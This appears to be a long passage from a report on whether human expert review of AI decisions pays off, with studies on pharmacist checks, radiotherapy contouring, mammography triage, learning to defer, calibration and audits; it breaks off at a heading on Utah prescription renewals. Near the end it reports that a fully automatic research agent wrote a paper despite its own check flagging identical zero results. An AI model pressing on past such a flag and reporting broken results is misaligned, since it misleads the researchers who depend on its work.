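Berger and colleagues' reanalysis tentatively supports giving reviewers feedback, but reviewers in medicine and farming often get little of it. A doctor who blocks a dose never sees what it would have done. A grower who harvests early learns what the crop sold for, but not what it would have sold for after ripening another week. Organisers can provide feedback by mixing in old cases with known results and telling reviewers afterwards how they did.

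Training physicians about AI does not seem to be enough by itself to stop them being misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of AI training. Half received sound advice from a language model on six cases, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. Physicians could ignore the advice, but those who received the errors scored 73%, against 85% for the rest. The study had no untrained group, so the training may have prevented a bigger drop.

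### Agreement with experts and benefit to patients

Nearly all these studies score decisions against the opinions of other experts. This is reasonable for eardrum examinations, where specialists can usually see what is wrong, but works less well where the experts may be mistaken.

The main test in the guideline study counted a recommendation as correct if it matched the official British one. In a separate exercise, Lin and colleagues asked 15 eye specialists to rate the official 2017 advice against offering patients lenses for both near and distant vision after cataract surgery. The specialists gave it an average of 1.53 out of 5, and only two agreed with it. A system that reproduced this advice word for word would have scored full marks on the main test. The specialists gave 3.73 to a new recommendation that experts wrote with the system and 3.87 to one that experts wrote alone, a difference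 that could easily be due to chance.

Even a correct diagnosis may not help the patient. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, point out that many thyroid cancers would never have caused illness. If an AI or a reviewer finds more of these cancers, measured accuracy could rise while more people have needless operations. One system in their review distinguished cancers from harmless lumps better than radiologists did, but its reduction in biopsies was estimated in a simulation. Li and Wang argue that researchers should follow patients on the existing route to treatment, with and without AI, and compare their outcomes.

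For expert review, the equivalent is a randomised trial that compares the system with and without a reviewer. ADVICE4U did not make this comparison. Such a trial needs to be large if the reviewer's main job is to stop rare disasters. If one decision in 1,000 caused serious harm and review halved that rate, researchers would need about 47,000 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

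A cheaper method is to plant known errors among the reviewer's ordinary cases, count how many the reviewer catches, and remove the rest before they take effect. With 200 planted errors, a hospital could estimate *d* to within about 7 percentage points. It could estimate *f* in the same way, using decisions known to be right. The estimate of *d* covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, and a reviewer who suspects a test may be more careful than usual.

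## What expert review costs in time, money and delay

Expert review may not be worthwhile even when reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. Reviewers spend time on each decision, must be paid for that time, and leave other work undone. Patients or crops can also suffer harm while a decision waits.

Adding the four together would count some of the cost twice. If a hospital can hire another pharmacist to do the checking, an hour of review costs an hour's wage. If it can't find one, it pays no extra wage, but other patients lose an hour of a pharmacist's time, which may be worth far more than the wage.

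### The speed of the loop

If an expert spent one minute reviewing each of an insulin pump's 288 daily adjustments, each patient would need 4.8 hours of review a day, or about 1,750 hours a year, which is roughly a full-time job. Reviewers would also have to work through the night and finish each check before the next reading made it out of date.

Slower decisions are much cheaper to review:

| Decision | How often | Expert time at one minute per decision |
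|---|---|---|
| Insulin pump adjustment | Every 5 minutes | 4.8 hours per patient per day |
| Sepsis doses (AI Clinician) | Every 4 hours | 6 minutes per patient per day |
| Insulin pump settings (ADVICE4U) | Every 3 weeks | 17 minutes per patient per year |
| Greenhouse harvest date | Once per crop | 1 minute per crop |

Even if a specialist spent 20 minutes on each change of pump settings, the reviews would take less than six hours per patient per year.

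### Approving an AI's consultation

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether physicians could save time by reviewing an AI's consultations instead of holding their own. Google's system, g-AMIE, asks a patient about symptoms and history by text chat, but is not allowed to give a diagnosis or personal advice. It then writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. A primary care physician edits both, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

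The physician can do this whenever it is convenient. By contrast, doctors who supervise Mo, a chat service from the company Alan, must rate every reply within 15 minutes. Vedadi and colleagues point out that such live supervision can grow only as fast as the supply of doctors.

In 60 scenarios with actors playing the patients, physicians took about 60% as long to review g-AMIE's work as to hold a full text consultation. However, the consultation times came from an earlier study, and the saving over an ordinary visit may be smaller because typing is slower than talking.

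Independent physicians rated the overall quality favourably in 68% of scenarios when g-AMIE took the history, compared with 43% when nurse practitioners or physician assistants took it under the same rules and 35% when early-career physicians did. These clinicians had not been trained to withhold advice during a consultation, so the comparison probably understates their ability.

The reviewers' edits improved the diagnosis in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. Reviewers reliably removed g-AMIE's made-up statements, but they also spent time shortening its long notes, and they found the work mentally tiring. Much of the reviewing time therefore served to have a licensed doctor take responsibility, and relatively little served to improve diagnoses.

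### Pharmacists and hospital drug orders

In US hospitals, a pharmacist usually checks a drug order before a nurse gives the drug. *Pharmacist intervention on prescribing errors* (Cabri, Barsegyan and colleagues, 2021) counted 7,187 errors that pharmacists stopped at 11 hospitals over six weeks. Of these, 3,349 could have caused serious harm and 175 could have been life-threatening. In one case, an order for 16 units of long-acting insulin had become 16 units per kilogram, or 984 units.

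Cabri and colleagues estimated that the checks avoided $874,000 in costs. They assumed that 2.6% of the serious and life-threatening errors would have caused harm, at a cost of $9,568 per case, so each error caught saved an average of $248. They did not compare this saving with the cost of the pharmacists' time.

Ojha, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Design and evaluation of an electronic prospective medication order review system*, measured how long pharmacists took to check medication orders at the Mayo Clinic's hospitals. They wrote automatic rules for ten common drugs and ran them in the background for five days, while pharmacists checked the same 13,404 orders without seeing the results. The median check took 10 seconds, and a quarter took 4 seconds or less. The rules passed 7,388 of the orders that pharmacists approved, and Ojha and colleagues calculated that letting those orders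 through automatically would free 28.7 hours a week.

They reached that figure by multiplying the number of orders by the median time. A quarter of the checks took 34 seconds or more, so the average was higher than the median. The real saving may therefore be larger, unless the long checks were mostly interruptions. But the estimate leaves out the work of keeping the rules up to date, which Ojha and colleagues consider the biggest challenge.

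The rules also passed 105 orders that pharmacists had changed or stopped, or that the prescriber had cancelled first. The most common reasons were a schedule change and a duplicate order, and the researchers found no significant safety concern. If a pharmacist costs $75 an hour, checking all 7,493 orders that the rules passed would cost about $1,560. At $248 per serious error, pharmacists would have to catch about six among those orders to cover the cost, and the researchers found none.

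Pharmacists' checks seem to be worth much more for riskier drugs. Ellison, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-verification Resulting in Medication Errors in the Emergency Department*, compared past orders approved by software with orders approved by pharmacists. For antibiotics and blood thinners in adults, they found errors in 32 of 251 automatic approvals and 10 of 251 pharmacist approvals. For children's drugs, the figures were 14 of 251 and 4 of 250. The software-approved and pharmacist-approved orders were for different drugs, so the pharmacists' checks may not account for the whole difference.

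### When waiting does harm

Adult orders in Ellison and colleagues' study took an average of 13 minutes to verify. If review prevented about 9 errors per 100 orders, preventing each error meant about two and a half hours of waiting in total, spread over 11 patients. Whether preventing an error justifies that delay depends on what the patients were waiting for.

Sometimes expert review causes no delay because other steps take longer. Gadson, Onyeji and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of IV Electrolyte Autoverification Compared to Pharmacist Verification*, studied 150 emergency orders for electrolytes (salts such as potassium) given through a drip. Pharmacist review added 3 minutes to approval, but patients waited a median of 40 minutes for the drip either way. The researchers found no clinically significant ordering errors with or without review, though a sample of 150 could easily miss a problem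 that affects one order in 100.

The evidence on antibiotics and similar drugs is less reassuring. Vo, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Autoverification Strategies on Time to Antimicrobial Administration*, studied an emergency department that had brought back pharmacist review. Patients received 68.7% of first doses within an hour under automatic approval and 58% under pharmacist review. These figures are compatible with anything from no loss to about 22 fewer timely doses per 100 under review, which could matter a great deal to patients with sepsis. Vo and colleagues concluded there was no difference because the result narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.055). Pharmacists also intervened on 20 orders per 100 after review returned, compared with 1.33 before, so the delay may have been worthwhile.

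The Joint Commission's *Medication Dispensing*, guidance from a body that accredits US hospitals, requires pharmacists to review all orders, with limited exceptions that include some cases where waiting could harm the patient. Becker's Hospital Review's *A ‘catch-22’ in hospital drug autoverification* reports that the share of hospitals that automatically approve orders for at least some drugs rose from 51.6% in 2016 to 73.4% in 2023.

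Scheduling can also cause delays, as it did for the patients in the voice-assistant trial who had to wait for clinicians to adjust their insulin.

### Who does the checking

A hospital can reduce the time spent on review by having pharmacists check prescriptions remotely. *Pharmacist Remote Review of Medication Prescriptions for Appropriateness* (2016) estimated that a pharmacist working from the pharmacy needed 108 minutes a day to check prescriptions for a children's intensive care unit with about four patients. Joining the ward round took 240 minutes. However, the remote pharmacist misses the local knowledge of nurses and parents.

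A lower-paid person can also make a first check. In *Effect of Pharmacy Student Peer Supervision* (2026), students listed patients' medicines and pharmacists corrected the lists. When another student had supervised the work first, the pharmacist's time fell from 23 to 11 minutes per list. This saving does not account for the supervising student's time.

A third way is to review fewer prescriptions. *Optimizing Hospital Electronic Prescribing Systems* describes a study by Jourdan and colleagues in which software picked out high-risk or restricted drugs for pharmacists to check. The researchers estimated that the checks saved €5.09 of public health spending for every euro they cost.

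### Correcting a machine's drawing

Before radiotherapy can be planned, the organs that the beams should spare must be outlined on the patient's scan. This is called *contouring*. Software can now draw the outlines in seconds, but staff still have to check and correct them.

*AI-Based Dose Compliance of Secondary Organs at Risk* (2026) found that outlining ten head and neck organs by hand took 21.2 minutes on average. The AI took 0.33 minutes, or 9.25 minutes with checking and correction. Review therefore took up 43% of the time the AI alone could have saved. *Feasibility of automated AI-based contouring and stable radiomic feature assessment* (2026) found that, for prostate scans, AI alone cut contouring time by about 90%, and AI with a physician's check cut it by about 60%.

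The time saved by correcting a program's outline instead of drawing one by hand varies by organ. *A clinical evaluation of the performance* (2023) tested five commercial programs and found that correcting the bowel outline took up to 206 seconds, about as long as drawing it by hand. Newer versions may need fewer corrections.

Gupta, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Economics achieved through the use of artificial intelligence–powered contouring solutions*, turned minutes into money at a network of cancer clinics in India. In 116 cases, editing the AI's outlines took 13.8 minutes less than drawing by hand. The researchers assumed a software cost of 250 rupees per case and tried three wages:

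| Clinician's hourly cost | Value of the time saved | Net saving per case |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 rupees | 287 rupees | 37 rupees |
| 2,500 rupees | 575 rupees | 325 rupees |
| 4,000 rupees | 920 rupees | 670 rupees |

At a wage below about 1,090 rupees an hour, the software would cost more than it saved. Even the small gain in the first row is doubtful, because the study recorded zero time for cases that needed no editing and so seems to have left out the minutes physicians spent looking at the outlines. One of the researchers also works for Varian, which belongs to the software's maker, Siemens Healthineers.

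The price of the software can matter as much as staff wages. *Artificial intelligence to speed up contouring in radiotherapy treatment planning* (2023), from NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the English health service, puts the price at £4 to £50 per plan. In its draft guidance, NICE calculated that the most expensive program would have to save about 47 minutes of a senior radiographer's time to pay for itself. At the same rate, saving 13.8 minutes would be worth about £15.

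Saving staff time doesn't necessarily mean patients start treatment sooner. *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring* (Inverarity, Caswell-Midwinter and colleagues, 2026) followed 626 patients' plans through eight English radiotherapy departments. AI cut the median contouring time from three days to less than one, but the median review time was three days with AI and one without. The median wait from scan to treatment was 17 days with AI and 15 without, which was not a significant difference.

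The main reason was that departments booked review sessions in advance at regular intervals, so the AI's finished outlines waited for the next session. But cancer doctors, who had to review every hand-drawn set of outlines, did the first review of only 38% of the AI's sets. Dosimetrists and radiographers did most of the rest, which left the doctors free for other patients.

### Too few farm advisers

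In farming, the main obstacle to review is often a shortage of experts. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) cites a 2019 figure of fewer than one extension worker, or farm adviser, per 750 farmers in India and a 2012 figure of fewer than one per 1,000 in Kenya. Trust Radio's *1 extension worker for 6,466 farmers worrisome* gives a 2025 estimate of one per 6,466 farm families in Nigeria. At that ratio, an adviser who works 1,700 hours a year could give each family about 16 minutes.

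Checking a chatbot's answers would take some of this time. *Farmer.Chat* (2024) reports that more than 15,000 farmers had asked the chatbot over 300,000 questions, or about 20 each. According to IFPRI, a food policy research institute, 165,000 farmers used it in the year to March 2025. If each farmer asked 20 questions and each check took two minutes, reviewing every answer would take 110,000 hours, the work of about 65 full-time advisers. At Nigeria's ratio of advisers to farm families, those advisers would otherwise serve about 420,000 families.

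This rough estimate relies on an assumed reading time and treats every question as equally risky. The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* reports that India's Kisan e-Mitra chatbot has handled over 8.2 million queries about government payments. A wrong answer about a payment is usually easier to put right than a wrong pesticide dose. For routine farming questions, it would be much cheaper for agronomists to check the library that a chatbot draws on, but they would miss any mistakes the chatbot made when applying the library to a particular field.

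### Queues and hurried approvals

Review gets slower and often worse as the number of cases grows. In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random for a single reviewer, and some take much longer than others. The average wait before a review starts is

$$W=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,s$$

where *s* is the average length of a review and *ρ* is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. With ten-minute reviews, the wait grows steeply:

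| Reviewer busy | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 10 minutes |
| 80% | 40 minutes |
| 90% | 90 minutes |
| 95% | 190 minutes |

If a manager adds 5% more cases because a reviewer is idle for a tenth of the day, the average wait would rise from 90 minutes to almost three hours. If the reviewer then spent eight minutes on each case instead of ten, the wait would fall to about 25 minutes. This gives a busy reviewer a strong reason to hurry, and the errors that an extra two minutes would have caught are harder to notice than the shorter queue.

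Alerts add to pharmacists' workload. Pharmacists in Vo and colleagues' study received 104 alerts per 100 orders and intervened on 20 of them, so if each intervention answered one alert, about four alerts in five led to no change. In Gadson and colleagues' study, alerts appeared on 18.7% of the orders that pharmacists checked, and pharmacists recorded an intervention on 2.7%. A pharmacist who has dismissed dozens of harmless alerts may dismiss the next one out of habit and approve a dangerous order, such as one for 984 units of insulin.

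In extreme cases, expert approval becomes a formality. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that a system at Cigna, a large US health insurer, let its doctors reject claims without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, and spending one minute per claim would have taken about 5,000. The Hospitalist reports that Cigna called a lawsuit over the system "highly questionable" and said it used the technology to verify billing codes for standard, low-cost procedures and to pay doctors faster.

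A fast check can still be careful. A pharmacist may need four seconds to approve a standard dose of a laxative, because the order is simple and software has already checked for allergies and interactions. But nobody can judge in 1.2 seconds, without opening the file, whether a patient needed a test. Such a check takes almost no time or money, but it catches almost no errors and may lead patients to think that a doctor has considered their case.

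### The cost of removing the reviewer

An organisation that stops reviewing decisions saves the reviewers' time, but errors that nobody catches cause harm, and someone has to write and update the automatic rules. At the Mayo Clinic, each rule took one to three hours to build after a team of pharmacists had agreed on its contents.

Audits take time too. The ten Mayo rules would pass about 10,000 orders a week. If a pharmacist audited 1% of them for five minutes each, the work would take more than eight hours, or about 30% of the time the rules saved. A smaller sample would take less time, but the pharmacist would probably find a new fault later, and more patients would receive wrong doses in the meantime.

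Expert review looks most expensive when the service is cheap. The $4 fee for an automated prescription renewal in Utah would pay for 96 seconds of a doctor's time at $150 an hour. But a low fee also leaves little money to compensate patients when something goes wrong.

None of the four studies of automatic drug approval estimated the cost of compensation, which could easily change the result. If removing a check led to one extra $1 million payout per million orders, it would add $1 to the cost of each order, whereas a ten-second check by a pharmacist paid $75 an hour costs 21 cents.

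## Choosing which cases an expert should review

A hospital or a farm can also have an expert review only some of a system's decisions and let the rest take effect. Researchers call it *deferral* when the system itself hands a case to a person instead of deciding it. Deferral saves expert time, but it protects people only if the expert sees the dangerous decisions.

### When a review pays for itself

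The classic rule for handing over cases comes from pattern recognition, the branch of engineering that builds machines to classify things such as printed letters. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, worked out the best way to trade errors against rejections, the cases that a machine declines to decide. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the rule in its modern form, in which the machine should reject a case when the expected loss from deciding it is at least as large as the penalty for rejecting it. In a two-class example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0.2 for a rejection, so the machine should decide only if it is at least 80% sure.

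Chow's rule gives every rejection the same cost, but someone still has to decide the rejected case and may get it wrong. Suppose that the system has a probability *p* of being wrong on a particular case and that a wrong decision costs *L*. As before, the reviewer corrects a wrong decision with probability *d* and spoils a right one with probability *f*. If a review costs *c*, it pays for itself when

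$$p\,d\,L-(1-p)\,f\,L>c \qquad\text{or, equivalently,}\qquad p>\frac{f+c/L}{d+f}$$

With *d* = 0.5, *f* = 0.01, *L* = $5,000 and *c* = $15, an expert should review a case if the system has more than about a 2.5% chance of being wrong. With a perfect reviewer (*d* = 1 and *f* = 0), the formula reduces to Chow's rule and the threshold falls to 0.3%. The reviewer's mistakes matter more here than the fee, since even a free review would be worthwhile only if the system's chance of being wrong were above about 2%.

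Suppose a system makes 900 easy decisions, each with a 0.5% chance of error, and 100 hard ones, each with a 10% chance. If an expert reviews all 1,000, at a cost of $15,000, they correct about 7.3 errors but introduce about 9.9, for a total loss of about $28,000. If the same expert reviews only the hard ones, at a cost of $1,500, they correct 5 errors and introduce 0.9, for a gain of about $19,000.

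The cost *c* should include any harm from waiting and, if reviewers are fully booked, the value of reviewing the cases they would have to leave. *Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images* similarly argues that a threshold for referring skin images should depend on how many dermatologists are available, how urgent the case is and how the harm of a missed cancer compares with that of a false alarm.

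### Spraying and watering

The same rule can identify which farm decisions an expert should review. In this invented example, an agronomist with the same *d* and *f* charges €20 per review. A wrong pesticide dose could leave residues that make a €10,000 crop unsaleable, so a review is worthwhile if the chance of a wrong dose is above about 2.4%. If that chance is 4%, a review is worth €84 on average after the fee.

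A mistake in a routine watering might cost €60 before the next day's watering corrects it. A review would then be worth its cost only if the system had more than a 67% chance of being wrong, so even a mediocre irrigation program can run without review.

But the same program might be watering seedlings in a heatwave, when a missed watering could cost €4,000. That lowers the referral threshold to about 3%. A farm should therefore base its referral rule on what is at stake that day, because a rule that exempted all irrigation would miss this case.

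### Learning where the expert is better

So far, *d* and *f* have been the same for every case, but experts are better at some cases than others. Suppose a system is wrong on 10% of one kind of case, and the expert corrects 5% of its errors and spoils 2% of its right answers. For every 1,000 such cases, review corrects 5 errors and introduces 18. On another kind, the system is wrong only 3% of the time, but the expert corrects 80% of the errors and spoils 0.5% of the right answers. Review then corrects 24 errors and introduces about 5. A system that referred the cases it was least sure about would send the expert the first kind, even though review reduces errors only on the second.

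Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed *learning to defer* to deal with this problem. They give the example of a program that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. It would normally pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the program should decide despite its doubts. They train the system to minimise

$$\sum_i \big[(1-s_i)\,\ell(y_i,m_i)+s_i\,\ell(y_i,h_i)\big]$$

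Here *y* is the correct answer, *m* is the system's answer, *h* is the expert's and *ℓ* is the loss from a wrong answer. The system sets *s* to 1 to defer a case and to 0 to decide it itself. If the expert's loss were the same on every case, the formula would reduce to ordinary rejection. Madras and colleagues reported better accuracy, fairness or both, but they simulated the experts because records of real experts' decisions were hard to obtain.

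A yes-or-no choice such as *s* is hard to train directly because a small adjustment to the system usually leaves every decision unchanged and occasionally flips one. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replaced the loss with a smooth substitute that leads to the best deferral rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model. Their method trains the part that decides and the part that defers together, using samples of the expert's decisions. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) describes a version in which deferring incurs a fixed loss *β* for the consultation, plus *α* if the expert is wrong. Here *α* corresponds to *L* in the review rule, and *β* to *c*.

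Researchers have since extended the method to several experts with different costs, according to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025). *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites work on incomplete records of experts' decisions, limits on each expert's workload, and experts who change over time. For example, if doctors lose skill after a hospital adopts AI, a system trained on their old decisions will keep sending them cases they no longer handle well.

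### CoDoC

In 2023, Google researchers tested deferral on clinicians' past decisions. Their program, CoDoC, works alongside an existing diagnostic AI. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, explain that it needs three facts about each past case: the AI's score from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certain disease), the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. From a few hundred cases, it learns at which scores the AI was more accurate than the clinician. It typically accepts the AI's result when the score is very low or very high, and defers to the clinician when the score is in between.

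On British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual reading by two radiologists, missed no more cancers and cut clinicians' workload by 66%, according to *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2023). In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% with three of the five AI products tested. But these were simulations on old records, so they didn't account for how clinicians might behave differently when software chooses their cases.

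### Studies in real breast screening programmes

Three large studies, all published after CoDoC, followed women through real screening programmes in which software sorted the mammograms:

| Study | Who read the mammograms that AI rated low-risk | Effect on reading | Cancers found per 1,000 women, with AI and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM, Germany | Two radiologists | Faster reading of low-risk mammograms | 6.7 and 5.7 |
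| MASAI, Sweden | Usually one radiologist instead of two | 44.2% less work | 6.4 and 5.0 |
| AITIC, Spain | Nobody | 63.6% fewer readings | 7.3 and 6.3 |

In the PRAIM study, 119 radiologists screened 461,818 women and chose case by case whether to use the AI. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* that the AI tagged 56.7% of the mammograms as normal. They calculated that if nobody had read these, the AI group's detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the control group's, compared with 17.6% higher with full reading, and 15% fewer women would have been recalled for more tests.

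The AI also alerted radiologists who were about to clear a mammogram that it had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts, and the second look led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every 11 alerts. They found only 20 cancers among the 154,891 mammograms in the AI group that the AI had tagged as normal, or about one in 7,700.

That second figure may be too reassuring. Radiologists in the control group, who did not see the tags, found 25 cancers among 107,164 mammograms tagged "normal", or one in about 4,300. Radiologists who saw a "normal" tag may have looked less carefully. They typically read those mammograms in 16 seconds, compared with 30 for untagged ones. But the numbers of cancers are small, and the radiologists' choice of when to use the AI could also explain the difference.

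MASAI is the strongest of the three because it randomised 105,915 women and counted the cancers found between screenings. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives its results for workload and detection. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports 1.55 cancers between screenings per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so reducing radiologists' reading workload did not appear to cause more cancers to be missed. However, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

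OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes AITIC, a study that compared two ways of reading the mammograms of 31,301 women. In the standard process, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the AI process, software passed 19,917 mammograms as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the other 11,384 with the AI's help. The AI process found 228 cancers and the standard one found 198.

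This gain is the net effect of helping radiologists with some mammograms and leaving the others unread. The standard process found 24 cancers that the AI process missed, and 11 of them were in mammograms that nobody had read in the AI process. Leaving mammograms unread therefore led to at least 11 missed cancers, but the AI's help with the rest more than offset this loss. These figures exclude cancers that both processes missed.

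Finding those 11 cancers took 39,834 readings, or about 3,600 each, compared with about 100 per cancer among the mammograms that the AI referred. At PRAIM's average of 39 seconds per reading of a "normal" mammogram, each cancer took about 39 hours of a radiologist's time. A health service with radiologists to spare might well consider that worthwhile, but one with a long queue of patients with symptoms would probably find more cancers by using those hours elsewhere.

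The AI process also recalled 5.5% of women, compared with 4.8% under standard reading. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* calls this noninferior, but the relative rise of 14.8% is well outside the trial's 5% margin. Some of the additional cancers were early growths that were confined to the milk ducts and might never have caused illness.

### Confident mistakes

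Every rule of this kind depends on *p*. Chow assumed that a machine knows the true probabilities, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that they are usually unknown in practice, so the system has to estimate them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

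False confidence is the most dangerous error. Suppose a system estimates its chance of being wrong at 0.5% when it is really 20%. With the costs in the first example, a review would be worth $445 on average, but the expert never sees the case because the estimate is below the 2.5% threshold.

*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* reports how well a system classified the pictures of the digestive tract it was most confident about. When the test pictures were a random sample from the same collection as the training pictures, the system was right on all of the most confident quarter. When the pictures differed in resolution, it was right on 85% of the most confident quarter but recognised only 61% of the abnormal pictures in it. If a hospital had let the system decide these cases alone, the system would have passed about four in ten of the abnormal ones as normal.

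One safeguard is *calibration*, which means adjusting the system's stated probabilities of error to match how often it is wrong. Of the decisions a calibrated system gives a 2% chance of error, about 2% are wrong. Engineers check this by grouping past decisions by stated probability and counting the errors in each group. If decisions rated at 2% are wrong 6% of the time, engineers can correct the stated probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that the system only needs to determine whether the probability is above or below the threshold, not its exact value.

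A system can be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated for the patients who most need expert review. Suppose it estimates a 1% chance of error for each of 1,000 doses, and 10 are wrong. If 2 of the 950 adult doses and 8 of the 50 children's doses are wrong, the error rate for children is 16%. The system is perfectly calibrated overall, yet it would refer none of the children's doses to an expert. Engineers have to check calibration separately for each important group, though small groups provide little data.

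Past cases are also a poor guide to new kinds of case, so a system needs a separate test for unfamiliar inputs. A simple test refers any patient whose age, weight or test results fall outside the range in the training data. Other tests measure how far a case is from the nearest training examples, or run several models and refer the case if they disagree. The skin cancer paper recommends a detector for tattoos, stitches, dressings and other things the system's training may not have covered. It also found that running several models repeatedly took much more time and memory.

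An unfamiliar case should go to the expert however confident the system is. But a check for unfamiliar cases can't detect a fact that never reached the system, such as the broken leg in Meehl's example, which keeps a man from his usual trip to the cinema. Where missing such a fact could be dangerous, a hospital can refer every case to the expert or have someone question the patient first.

### Checking the cases that nobody reviewed

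A system's referral rate, such as the escalation rate of Utah's prescription-renewal program, does not show how many dangerous cases it failed to refer. To find out, an expert has to review some of the cases the system did not refer.

Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, suggest that radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays that software has passed as normal. Hospitals usually find reading errors by comparing radiologists' reports, which is impossible if no radiologist wrote one. Staff also report few of the faults they notice in medical devices. This audit can reveal *drift*, a gradual loss of accuracy as patients, scanners or standards change. UK hospitals cannot yet let software report X-rays on its own, because radiation rules require a human to sign off each report.

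Audits catch common errors but often miss rare ones. If radiologists had audited 5% of AITIC's unread mammograms, they would have read about 1,000 and found an average of 0.55 cancers, so more likely than not they would have found none. If the rate of missed cancers had been ten times higher, they would almost certainly have found at least one.

An organisation can audit more decisions where errors are likely, such as after a software update, at a new clinic or just below the referral threshold. It must then weight each group by its share of all decisions, or the overall error rate will look too high. PRAIM also gives a reason to hide the system's "normal" tag from the auditor. If staff hold back the sampled decisions until the expert has checked them, the audit can also protect the patients affected.

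### A reviewer who sees only hard cases

Sorting the cases also changes the reviewer's job. In AITIC, radiologists found cancer in about 1 in 50 of the mammograms they read in the AI process, compared with 1 in 158 under standard reading. The higher rate could make them more alert. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* warns that radiologists who spend most of their time on normal X-rays may stop looking too soon and miss abnormalities.

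Nash and colleagues have the opposite worry. Reading one difficult X-ray after another is tiring, and radiologists who rarely see a normal one may become less sure of what normal looks like. They might then call healthy patients back for more tests, which would raise *f*. Trainees would also have fewer chances to learn to recognise a normal X-ray. Nash and colleagues suggest more breaks and a random share of normal cases in each reviewer's list. These can also be the audit cases.

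There is little direct evidence for either effect. But a hospital should not set its threshold using values of *d* and *f* from when its experts reviewed every case. The referred cases are harder, so the experts will probably correct a smaller share of the errors, and a review will be worth less than the formula predicts.

### Choosing the moment in a longer task

Some tasks involve a series of decisions, so the designer has to choose which ones an expert should review. In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared seven levels of human involvement in a system that carries out machine-learning research in 23 stages, from choosing a question to checking the citations. They ran each level on the same ten topics and scored the resulting papers from 1 to 10, accepting those that scored at least 5.

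| Level | Stages with human input | Valid papers | Average score | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | None | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Gate-Only | 3 fixed checkpoints | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Pre-Experiment | 3 early stages | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | 3 late stages | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| CoPilot | 6 stages, early and late | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Thorough | 8 stages, at the ends of phases | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
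| Step-by-Step | All 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

Human input at six chosen stages produced better papers than approval at every stage. Early advice kept the experiments small enough to finish, and late advice kept the conclusions in line with the results. On one topic, the fully automatic system compared eight methods and got zero for all of them. A built-in check flagged the identical results, but the system wrote the paper anyway. Its test for made-up numbers found nothing wrong because the zeros were real measurements.

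However, no live experts took part. The researchers scripted the interventions in advance, and most of those in the Step-by-Step runs only approved the stage. So the comparison can't show whether an expert who examined every stage would help, or how soon such an expert would tire. On the topic with the zeros, the CoPilot script included an instruction to check that the methods gave different results, which a live expert might not have thought to request.

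The results also varied a lot by chance. When Liu and colleagues ran the fully automatic system three times per topic and kept the best paper, the average score rose from 4.03 to 5.62. With ten topics, the difference between seven accepted papers and five could easily be due to chance, although the gap in average scores is harder to explain that way.

The system can also choose when to ask for human input. A feature called SmartPause pauses the system when its uncertainty passes a threshold, and does so more often at stages where the researcher has frequently overridden it. This resembles learning to defer, except that SmartPause learns from the person's approvals instead of from the correct answers. If a hurried researcher approves everything, SmartPause will pause less and less, even at the stages where the system makes most of its mistakes.

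## Withdrawing review in stages: prescription renewals in Utah

Since January 2026, Utah has been running a trial in which a company called Doctronic offers residents an AI system that renews their existing prescriptions for $4 each. The trial goes further than most because the plan is to withdraw doctors' review in stages. Doctors check the system's first decisions before they take effect, later ones afterwards, and eventually only a sample.

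### How a renewal works

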